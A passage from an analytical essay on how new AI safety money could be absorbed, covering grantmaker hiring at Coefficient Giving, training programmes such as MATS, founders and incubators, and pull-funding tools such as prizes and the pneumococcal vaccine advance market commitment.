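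The value of additional grantmakers might plausibly hold up for a while. A colleague who commented on Mendel's post said that new grantmakers open up new areas instead of just choosing better among marginal proposals. Without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and in theoretical research, because nobody else knew those subjects as well. New grantmakers would keep adding value this way as long as there are neglected areas and people who understand them.

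Coefficient Giving then grew even faster. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building combined, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

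New staff can explain little of that August total, because applications for a large hiring round had closed only in late May and candidates were still waiting for answers in June. The change in procedure that Oehlsen described is a more likely explanation. Investigations became shorter, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. In one case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

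Grants also became much bigger. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three amounts total about $298 million, as much as 13 people would direct in a year at the earlier rate. Some of the money covers later years, but the amount one person can direct in a year is clearly not fixed.

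A reader of Muehlhauser's post who had done some work on starting new organisations asked in May why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less rigorously. Hazell replied in June that funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. This seems worthwhile for renewals, where the grantmaker has years of experience with the recipient. For unknown applicants, it leads to more bad grants, which the funder may not discover until the money is spent.

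Oehlsen still named staff time as the main limit on what Coefficient Giving could achieve. She did not say whether value per dollar had held up during 2026. If it had, quicker decisions and larger grants could have partly substituted for more staff all along. They can't do so indefinitely, because Redwood and Epoch can't triple every year.

### Why hiring is slow

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised more than ten posts across five teams that work on AI and biological catastrophes. It said its average grantmaker was responsible for over $10 million a year, and that many moved far more, some over $50 million in their first year. Muehlhauser wrote that the AI teams routinely hired fewer people than planned in their hiring rounds. They had just extended this round's deadline because too few people had applied.

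More than 1,500 people eventually applied, according to a rejection email that one of them posted under Muehlhauser's article. A pool that large can still include very few suitable people, so the shortage may be real, although several readers concluded that it was imaginary. The number of applicants shows, however, that the shortage is of people who meet Coefficient Giving's standard, which is partly a choice.

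According to the email, successful candidates already knew AI safety or a neighbouring field, proposed important and neglected projects, and reasoned well under uncertainty in a short assignment. For technical posts, Mendel wanted people who could succeed as researchers and knew the field and the people in it. Most such people like research and have settled jobs. When Mendel received his own offer, he was the only candidate left, and he learned that the post would go unfilled if he refused.

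Grantmakers can start with little experience. Muehlhauser said that four members of his team had joined from undergraduate or graduate study and had all moved large sums within 18 months. But the Penrose effect still limited his hiring, because he could hire only so many people like them before he needed more experienced managers.

Delegation is also riskier in grantmaking than in research. A manager can read a junior researcher's paper before it is published, but checking a recommendation to spend $5 million can mean repeating much of the investigation. Hazell therefore thought it reasonable for funders to give new grantmakers authority slowly.

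When a reader asked Muehlhauser why he didn't make an offer to the runner-up, he replied that the runner-up was often below the bar and that managers' time was also scarce. Mendel feared that a much lower bar would do diffuse, long-term damage, but he admitted that his team might be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past. If a merely good grantmaker gets $10 million granted a year sooner and makes no disastrous grants, turning that person away is a large loss. But a funder may not be able to tell in advance who will make disastrous grants.

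As Coefficient Giving came to expect powerful AI sooner, it also moved towards active grantmaking, which takes more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser's team stopped inviting applications under one of its programmes to free up time for this work. A funder can therefore need more grantmakers even if it has no more money to give.

### Training and recruiting more of them

A donor who wants to pay for more grantmakers has few established programmes to fund. 80,000 Hours found few formal ways into the job, which it blamed partly on funders' high standards. The work is also hard to learn from outside because the reasoning behind most grants stays in private documents, whereas a would-be policy researcher can read hundreds of published papers.

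Fellowships can give trainees access to it. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety centre Constellation, has a strategy and governance stream with more than 25 mentors, some of them from Coefficient Giving. It is scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2027 (Constellation, 2026), so its fellows will finish about three months before most of Anthropic's shareholders can sell freely. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That is encouraging for the fellowship as a whole, but it is weak evidence about grantmaking because those fellows worked on many different things.

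MATS, a research training programme, offers something closer to an apprenticeship. In the stream it describes in *Coefficient Giving*, fellows work as junior grantmakers on the technical safety team. They help lead grant investigations, interview experts about possible new projects, pitch neglected work to researchers and draft parts of calls for proposals. The listed mentors include two of the team's programme officers, one of whom is Mendel. A fellow who becomes useful within a few months could soon save the mentors as much time as they spent teaching.

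Courses need less of a mentor's time per student but can't offer the same practice. The charity incubator Ambitious Impact trains people in philanthropy generally, including grantmaking. Kim has begun preparing a course called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals, and in May she asked grantmakers in the comments on Muehlhauser's post to help write it. Such a course might be most useful for people who already know how to make grants in another field and lack only the background in AI safety.

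Recruits from outside could be productive sooner than graduates. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to lead its American AI policy work. In the summer it also advertised for several recruiters, including some who might specialise in headhunting. Peter Slattery, another reader of Muehlhauser's post, suggested approaching people with strong records in forecasting. He also proposed starting people on very small grants or part-time work and giving the best of them larger budgets. Funders could then judge candidates by their actual decisions, and candidates could find out whether they like the job before leaving another one. But good results from a few small grants may be due largely to luck, so the early stage would have to last long enough to show whether a candidate has good judgment.

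Another option is to reduce the work grantmakers have to do. As *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) points out, an applicant usually has to spot a problem, design a project and be the right person to run it. The Institute for Progress's Launch Sequence programme separates these tasks. Anyone can submit an idea, even if they don't want to carry it out. The institute pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps to find funding and someone to lead the project. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find and define neglected problems. If that worked, a grantmaker could receive a finished plan and judge only whether a particular person could carry it out.

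### Could temporary evaluators do the job?

The blogger Scott Alexander made the most serious objection to the whole view in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He could not see why $50 million should go unspent for lack of someone to investigate them.

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It hires community members, sometimes including Alexander, as temporary evaluators who look into applicants for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if good grantmaking is too hard for temporary evaluators, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

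Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is harder to get.
- It may be able to spend more usefully, but not usefully enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It may have gained room for more funding since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't check every recipient again every few months.
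- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal or an expansion that nobody has had time to investigate.

Of the four reasons, only the infrequent checks and the queue support his claim about grantmakers. Hiring more people at Coefficient Giving would not help an organisation that wants other funders, unless those people advised other donors. An organisation whose next project falls below the funding bar needs a better project or a lower bar. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $50 million each reason accounts for. Another reader noted that almost all of the five had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the previous year, though perhaps less than Alexander had in mind.

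He could have taken the point about delay further. If a funder lacks time to re-examine a trusted organisation every few months, it can approve a larger grant at the start and release part of it when the organisation reaches an agreed size. The very large grants to Redwood and Epoch later that summer were a step towards this.

It is less clear that temporary evaluators would save labour. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants worth $35 million in 2025, or about $390,000 each, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It expects to give about $30 million in 2026 with eight staff, or under $4 million per staff member. Coefficient Giving will give about $14 million per staff member, with a staff of 70. The comparison is rough, and much of the difference comes from the size of the grants, but it provides no evidence that the fund has found a way to give a billion dollars with fewer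 people. Its method may be more useful for bringing in people who would never take the job full-time than for saving labour. Lightcone Commons, a new body with $20 million to give in 2026, is trying to make the same process quicker and run it four times a year.

Muehlhauser's best reply was that his new hires would do a different kind of work. They would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as far as he knew, responds almost entirely to applications. If so, its evaluators could be doing a useful job without being able to do the work he was hiring for. But this changes the original claim, because existing organisations could use some of the money that was supposed to sit in an account. The claim is now that Coefficient Giving lacks people who can create something better to spend it on.

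In a July comment on the same post, Aaron Scher said he thought the field had a lot of money and few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would be useful only if they could produce strong applicants. He had seen no evidence that convinced him they could. Hazell's account of good proposals stuck in a queue suggests a different situation, in which even a passive grantmaker would be useful. Both may be accurate for different programmes. As a funder's queue shrinks, the value of its next hire depends more on success at active grantmaking.

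In some promising cases, grantmakers have encouraged grantees to expand their plans. Mendel says that a researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged him and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to think bigger and gave them $1 million, and they founded Theorem, which develops methods for proving that software behaves as intended. Gross and Agrawal say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. 80,000 Hours reports that Hazell suggested the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy add a fellowship in practical policy skills to its research. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead.

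Funders chose these stories, and successes are easier to publish than failures. A list of every organisation that Coefficient Giving had tried to create, including those that never found a leader or closed within two years, would be much better evidence. The reader who had asked about rigour suspected that a person usually does more good by founding one organisation than by getting others to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and the most able people are already doing something as good. Muehlhauser accepted that founders were scarce too, but thought that grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time searching.

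## The view that founders, managers and mentors are the scarcest input

Even a field with plenty of grantmakers needs many more people to do the work that the grants pay for. In May 2026, Ransohoff estimated how many of each the new AI wealth would require across every cause it might support, not only AI safety. Donors giving $50 billion a year in grants of $1 million would make 50,000 grants and need about 5,000 staff to choose them, or 500 staff if each grant were $10 million. But if all the money went to organisations like the Institute for Progress, they would need about 200,000 employees.

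A grantmaker who makes $1 million grants would therefore keep 40 other people employed, and one who makes $10 million grants would keep 400 employed. Larger grants save grantmakers' time, but people are still needed to do the work. Ransohoff predicted that once there were enough grantmakers, the shortage would move to good organisations to fund, and then to people for those organisations to hire.

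The same calculation can be done for AI safety alone. Ransohoff's figures imply a cost of $250,000 per employee, while Coefficient Giving's AI grants, divided among the estimated 1,400 people in the field, come to about $700,000 each. The table uses both figures, along with the low and high estimates of new money, and assumes the field grows by a quarter each year, roughly its present pace.

| New AI safety money each year | Cost per person | Extra people needed | Years to add them |
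|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $700,000 | 570 | 1.5 |
| $400 million | $250,000 | 1,600 | 3.4 |
| $3.7 billion | $700,000 | 5,300 | 7 |
| $3.7 billion | $250,000 | 14,800 | 11 |

Even the low estimate would take the field between one and a half and three and a half years to staff.

### How a newcomer becomes a safety researcher

MATS is the best-documented way into safety research, and it also trains junior grantmakers. It grew out of a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme for software engineers. Coefficient Giving gave the project $250,000 in 2019. MATS ran its first cohort more than two years later, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. In May 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $23.6 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. Cohorts now have about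 120 fellows.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 2,210 people completed applications for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against set criteria. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made offers to about 120 people, or about 5% of applicants. It admitted between 4% and 7% in earlier cohorts.

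MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with one or more mentors. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and roughly 80% of those who apply are accepted, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Applications for the next cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. Fellows who applied in September and stay for the extension will finish between October 2027 and April 2028, 13 to 19 months after applying, and most will still need supervision in their first job.

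### What the placement figures measure

Alexander Berger has cited MATS as one of Coefficient Giving's great successes, partly because over 80% of its alumni reportedly work full-time in AI safety. MATS now puts the figure at 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. Both figures are high, but MATS admits only one applicant in 18, so it selects people who were already likely to find safety jobs.

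Nobody has measured how much difference the training makes. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS, one of the more open programmes, had a 46% response rate. In its survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this suggests that many were committed enough to get into the field anyway.

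The audit proposed an inexpensive test in which programmes would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, and look up who was working in AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their records. Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort. Some who just missed one cohort will therefore join a later one, so the test would partly measure the effect of getting in sooner.

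Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to get the strongest people into safety work as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 14% of respondents credited the programme with bringing a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six. Those are people's guesses about their own careers, but a few months matter if powerful AI is only a few years away.

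A commenter who works on ML4Good, a similar programme, said that it runs each cohort of 15 mostly for the sake of the best three members, and that comparing borderline applicants would not show how the programme affects those three. Another commenter suggested that a few people might account for most of a programme's impact, and Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems true of getting a job, but less obviously true of founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research group Apollo after taking part in MATS, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he is right, helping to create Apollo may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements.

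Alumni also benefit in ways that don't make them better researchers. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what the programme had done for them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. A CV and a reference mostly help employers recognise someone who is already good. That saves employers a lot of effort, but it adds to the field's absorptive capacity only if employers would otherwise have left the post empty or filled it badly.

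The audit found no programme that had tested this, and employers may not be short of beginners. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is more than the 1,400 counted as working in the whole field. Some attend more than one programme and others are still students, but there clearly aren't enough junior posts for all of them.

### Which posts are hard to fill

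In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He reported that a major obstacle to growth at technical organisations was the small number of senior researchers who could mentor others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even if there is money to hire more.

Organisations in this position hire only people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate, since a hiring mistake would use up scarce senior time. As a result, many promising juniors do not get the experience that would make them senior. Some employers thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or needed close guidance.

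A few larger organisations had enough supervisors for more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. For policy work, employers mainly wanted people who had worked in government, because much of what matters there is hard to learn from reading. Teichman spoke to fewer people in policy, and he describes the whole exercise as a collection of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also raises money to train researchers, which could have biased the findings, although the finding that juniors are plentiful does not help its case for funding.

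The shortage outside research may be worse. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or organiser may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They attribute this partly to a lack of training. There are about 20 research fellowships, against roughly seven for everything else, which together train about 300 people a year. In June 2026 the two organisations started a three-month residency for 15 to 30 people who want to run projects rather than do research.

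### Whether mentors or places run out first

MATS's records don't fully support the claim that mentors are scarce. The table combines MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24, Longterm Wiki's figures for summer 2025, and MATS's account of summer 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

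The number of mentors rose fivefold in two and a half years, while the number of fellows doubled. Part of the fall in the last column may come from mentors sharing fellows. But MATS also turned willing mentors away. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the programme expected to take 80.

Kidd's explanation is that good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. MATS asks outside experts which research directions are worth supporting, and those experts may have thought that only a third of the 223 places would be well used. Or the programme may have lacked the money, staff or housing for more places. If good mentors were the limit, a larger grant would lead to worse supervision, but if housing and staff were the limit, it would pay for more fellows within a year.

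MATS's later growth suggests that a shortage of places was at least part of the problem. The program went from about 80 fellows per cohort to 120 and, from autumn 2026, from two cohorts a year to three. It found mentors for all the fellows, though nobody outside the program can tell whether the newest mentors are as good as the earlier ones.

*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraint. It reports that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while the number of researchers MATS put to work grew by only 1.25. The 1.8 looks high for recent years, since completed applications rose from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. That is still faster than 1.25, so the backlog Kidd describes is real.

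Other programmes have grown by asking less of everyone involved. SPAR, which is remote and part-time and pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in one batch, roughly three times as many as MATS at the time. The comment that gives this figure, *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, says that SPAR's participants probably have significantly less research impact on average. That may well be true, but SPAR could still produce more impact per dollar. A funder would need outcome data from both programmes to tell.

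### Growing from ten people to 200

The director of a ten-person group can know every project, interview every candidate and read every paper before it goes out. At 50 people that is no longer possible. If one manager can look after about seven people, the group needs seven managers, and the director spends most of the week on them instead of on research. At 200 people it needs about 29 managers and four more to manage those, and possibly nobody in the group has managed managers before. By then the group also needs professional finance, recruitment and security staff, whose work the founders of a small group often do in the evenings.

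Growing from 50 to 200 people therefore takes 22 additional first-line managers. Groups usually promote their own researchers, but each promotion leaves less time for research, and a brilliant researcher may be a poor manager. Some organisations instead employ research managers, who keep projects on schedule and help junior staff with problems but leave the scientific direction to someone else. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research managers and valued their help at $3,000. If all 20 mentors gained that much, they would have done the work of 22, which is useful but not nearly enough to remove the need for senior researchers.

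Many organisations also lack senior operations staff. A good head of operations can free a director to take on several more researchers. Candidates tend to be either young people who know AI safety or experienced managers who don't, but most organisations want someone with both management experience and knowledge of the field.

MATS is a rare case where outsiders can follow the changes. With five fellows, it needed no permanent staff. By winter 2023–24 it had research managers and was planning an advisory board for choosing mentors. Until 2026, the mentors in each stream reviewed their own applicants. MATS then received 2,210 applications, so it centralised the first rounds of review and used a language model for much of the reading. Each of these steps took decisions away from the people closest to the research, which was probably unavoidable. MATS took about four years to grow from a handful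 of fellows to more than a hundred.

Kairos will show whether an organisation can do this faster. It had three employees until the spring of 2026 and now supports AI safety groups at many universities. Thomas-Walters reports that it has raised $50 million, based on a review of about 80 people that Kairos called shallow. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 200 employees for a year. Kairos may well spread the money over several years or give much of it to student groups, but it will still have to hire managers very quickly for an organisation of its size.

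### Starting new organisations

Donors could avoid some of these difficulties by funding many small organisations instead of a few large ones. Twenty groups of ten people need no middle managers, but they need 20 founders, 20 boards and 20 sets of accounts.

Kidd argues that AI safety discourages people from founding organisations because researchers get more status, often better pay, and easier access to the offices where grantmakers spend their time. The field's best-known founders also do research, so someone who is good at building organisations but has no papers may not see a place for themselves there. Kidd adds that funders have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, fearing that quick growth would lower the field's quality, while AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year. He calls the essay a set of "hot takes", and he is a founder himself.

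The evidence that founders are scarce is mostly anecdotal. Nobody has published how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive. MATS had supported over 500 researchers by early 2026, and about 10% of its alumni had together co-founded more than 30 organisations or research teams, about one for every 17 fellows. Research training therefore produces founders, but slowly and as a by-product. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders, whose first fellows finished on 4 December.

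More founders would not necessarily be good for safety. One reader told Kidd that the main examples of founders from AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. A programme that recruits ambitious people and teaches them to raise money can't fully control what they build afterwards.

Incubators try to produce founders deliberately. Catalyze's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* proposed a three-month course for up to 20 people, who would find a co-founder, get advice from experts and meet possible funders. Catalyze planned to hold it in London in the first half of 2024, but the pilot took place in the winter of 2024–25. Eleven organisations took part, and Catalyze said soon afterwards that a number of them had received initial funding. Eleven is a lot for one small course, but it would be much more informative to know whether the organisations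 are still running and whether their research is good.

Seldon Labs runs a similar programme for companies that sell AI security and assurance. The teams in its first batch, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised more than $10 million. When someone in the field asked how much of this would have happened anyway, co-founder Esben Kran credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment, with making Workshop Labs's funding round succeed, and with blocking an investor who might have wrecked one company's mission. The $565,000 is under 6% of the total raised, although counting the Workshop Labs round would raise that share.

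Such companies add to the field's capacity, but they may not help donors spend their money, since a successful one will take its capital from investors. Seldon also said its second batch could fail if strong founders joined AI companies instead, or if the start-ups drifted from safety towards whatever customers will pay for.

*AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) describes Ambitious Impact's incubator for companies whose founders pledge half their proceeds to charity. Two rounds drew over 3,000 applications, and the organisation chose 38 founders, who started 24 companies. It was pleasantly surprised by their quality. It will not run another round for now, but would like someone else to run an amended version. So able people will apply if somebody offers a credible route, at least for business. The programme was not about AI safety, where founders also need to understand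 the subject.

Funders can also back someone who already has a reputation, as Coefficient Giving did with Geoffrey Irving's Resolution. Experienced leaders can attract senior colleagues at once and may need no incubator. But they and their colleagues usually leave other important work, so the field gains less than the size of the new organisation suggests.

### Separating the plan from the founder

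Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing wants to divide the founder's job. In an essay that won a prize from Manifund, he claims that strategy and execution are largely separate skills that different people can supply. He thinks many important problems go unsolved because they fit no existing organisation. Atlas wants to employ "field strategists" to define such problems and make it easy for the right person to take them on. The Institute for Progress's Launch Sequence already works partly this way, since it pays for ideas and then looks for people to lead them.

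If Miyazono is right, the supply of founders is much larger than it looks. Good executives who know little about AI safety could run projects that others had designed, and researchers with good ideas could stay in research. Ambitious Impact (AIM) has long worked like this in other fields. Its *Want to start a philanthropic organization?* describes a two-month programme in which participants receive a researched idea and a carefully matched co-founder, although they may also bring their own idea.

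A plan may fail when it is handed to someone else. In Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the judge who chose Miyazono's essay noted that Sam Altman thinks a strategy can't be passed to someone else, but wondered whether public goods differ from start-ups. One person who has applied to become a field strategist described spending five to eight years pitching ideas in the hope that others would take them up, and found the results exasperating.

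Whether a founder can work from someone else's plan probably depends on how often the plan has to change. A founder can follow a written plan for a charity that distributes a known medicine, because the medicine and the patients stay much the same. The plan for a new research agenda may be out of date within six months, and someone who never understood the reasoning behind it will struggle to write the next one. Handover therefore looks most promising for conferences, training courses, shared computing services and security standards, where an outsider can fairly easily judge whether the work is going well. The Launch Sequence could test this by reporting how many of its published plans found a leader, and what those leaders had changed a year later.

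### How long each route takes

Suppose a donor pays for new capacity in January 2027. The dates below combine the programmes' schedules with guesses about the later steps, for which there is little data.

| Route | What has to happen | When it adds usable capacity |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced manager joins an existing group | A search, then several months learning the work | Late 2027 |
| A new researcher trains through a fellowship | A summer 2027 cohort, then a 6 to 12 month extension | March to September 2028 |
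| An incubator produces a new organisation | A three-month course, fundraising and first hires | During 2028 |
| Somebody starts a new training programme | A year or more before the first cohort | 2028, on a small scale |
| A newcomer becomes a mentor | A fellowship, then at least two years of research | 2030 or later |

MATS can't use the donor's money to add fellows to its January 2027 cohort, because the offers have already gone out, but it could add them to the summer cohort. Kidd says the programme's most valuable results, such as new organisations and influential research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends, which for a summer 2027 cohort would be between early 2028 and early 2029.

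New programmes are even slower. Catalyze's pilot started at least half a year late, and MATS took about six years from its first grant to reach cohorts of nearly a hundred. A later programme could grow faster by copying what MATS learned, but it would compete for the same mentors.

The fastest route in the table depends on people who already know how to manage. Universities, government and industry have many of them, and a group could hire one within months if it were willing to teach them about AI safety. Few of the field's training programmes are designed for experienced managers. Most take people near the start of their careers, who will not be ready to run a team or organisation when the Anthropic money becomes available.

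## The view that money should depend less on grantmakers' time

Training managers and grantmakers takes years, but much of the new money could arrive within months. Some writers therefore propose changing how donors give it away. If grantmakers keep reading proposals one at a time, making twice as many grants of the same size will require twice as many grantmakers.

Pull funding could make giving depend less on grantmakers' time. The donor promises to pay for a specified result, and whoever delivers it gets the money. Writing the specification takes about as long for a $100 million prize as for a $50 million one. *pulling on ai safety with money*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that prizes worth billions would also attract investors, who would back promising teams in return for a stake in them. The investors would do much of the work of choosing teams, and would lose their own money if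 they chose badly. donychristie, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, would make pull funding the largest part of the OpenAI Foundation's giving.

### What each method needs

A prize needs a result that judges can check. A bounty is a smaller prize for a narrower result, such as reproducing a paper's main finding. Both leave the cost of failure with the entrants, which puts off people who can't afford to work unpaid for a year. Competitors also have a reason to hide what they learn, so several teams may solve the same intermediate problem separately. Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* suggests paying for partial results if the team shares them.

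Small prizes may take more staff time per dollar than grants. Hazell's estimate implies that a grantmaker directs $22 million a year, or about $480,000 per working week. If an expert needs three weeks to specify and judge a bounty, the bounty saves time only if it pays more than $1.4 million. Giving away $100 million in bounties of $250,000 would take about 26 years of expert work, nearly six times as much as giving it away in ordinary grants. Paying the winners can also take some administration. Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving advises, lists $20,000 of prizes for a student hackathon's safety category as six separate grants.

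An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if somebody makes it to specification. It only works if somebody wants to use the product. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A donor could pay for thousands of these devices, but they would be useless until operators agreed to install them.

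Standard grants on fixed terms mainly save time on negotiation. Y Combinator, which backs start-ups, chooses companies in batches and offers each one the same $500,000 deal. An AI safety funder could similarly offer $150,000 for a year's work to anyone who has finished a recognised fellowship and has a mentor's recommendation. Someone would still have to decide which fellowships count and check some of the results. Y Combinator can tolerate many failures because a few very successful companies make up for them, and the companies' value eventually shows which choices were good. A charitable funder doesn't get its money back or receive such a clear signal, so fixed terms suit a junior researcher's salary better than an unusual new organisation.

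With regranting, a funder gives a budget to another person or organization, which chooses the final recipients. Choosing 20 regrantors may take the funder as long as investigating 20 grants, but each regrantor can then make a dozen grants. The work moves to people who know a subject well and may not want a full-time job, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators, but the total amount of work doesn't fall.

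Regrantors can also shut down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum, an industry body those four companies founded, took over the fund.

Funders can probably move large sums fastest by giving more to organisations they already trust. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI obtained these commitments during 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. To limit the risk of such a grant, a funder could approve $30 million, pay $10 million immediately, and release the rest in two parts when the organisation reaches agreed milestones. The funder would then carry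 out one investigation and two short checks instead of three investigations.

A badly chosen milestone can do harm, however. If the second $10 million depends on having 60 staff, the director has a reason to hire weak candidates quickly. Asking outside experts to judge a sample of recent work is a better test, but it takes time from senior researchers, who are already too few to mentor newcomers. Milestone grants also do little for a good group that no funder knows.

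### A vaccine commitment that partly worked

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, economists who helped design the commitment, explain how it worked (*Advance Market Commitments*, 2020).

Each manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. Its share of the $1.5 billion fund equaled its share of the 200 million doses a year that planners expected poor countries to need. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. If it had paid a bonus per dose without requiring a set capacity, a single manufacturer with a small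 factory could have collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

By 2020, more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But the children might have received it without the purchase commitment, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Their closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, supported over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But this compares only two vaccines, which differed in more than how donors paid for them.

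Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, found that the commitment had very little effect on research. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when donors chose the disease. GSK and Pfizer did build extra manufacturing capacity in response, and 53 countries introduced the vaccine within six years, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine. However, by March 2015 Gavi had also spent $1.18 billion of other money on the vaccine, more than the $851 million paid out through the commitment. In its summary of a later evaluation, Gavi again reports no evidence of faster research and concedes that demand might have been high anyway.

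*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is harsher. MSF points out that a vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and argues that poor countries lacked it because of its price. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund. Because of shortages between 2012 and 2014, an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. The AMC's design caused part of the shortage. UNICEF, which bought the doses, held back some orders to attract a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded production less than they might have.

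Kremer and colleagues argue that offering too low a price would have been a worse mistake than offering too high a one. By one of their calculations, $3.50 a dose was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse. They accept that at least one of the two manufacturers would probably have taken less.

The commitment probably got factories built sooner for a product that almost existed. That is much weaker evidence that donors can use such commitments to bring about a discovery. AI safety donors might therefore do better to start with tools that already work in a laboratory and need wider use.

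### A Moon prize that nobody won

The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $20 million to the first team that landed a spacecraft on the Moon, moved a rover 500 metres and sent back video. Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One* reports that more than two dozen teams entered after the announcement in 2007, and that XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, extended the deadline at least three times. In January 2018 XPRIZE said that none of the five remaining teams would launch before the final deadline in March.

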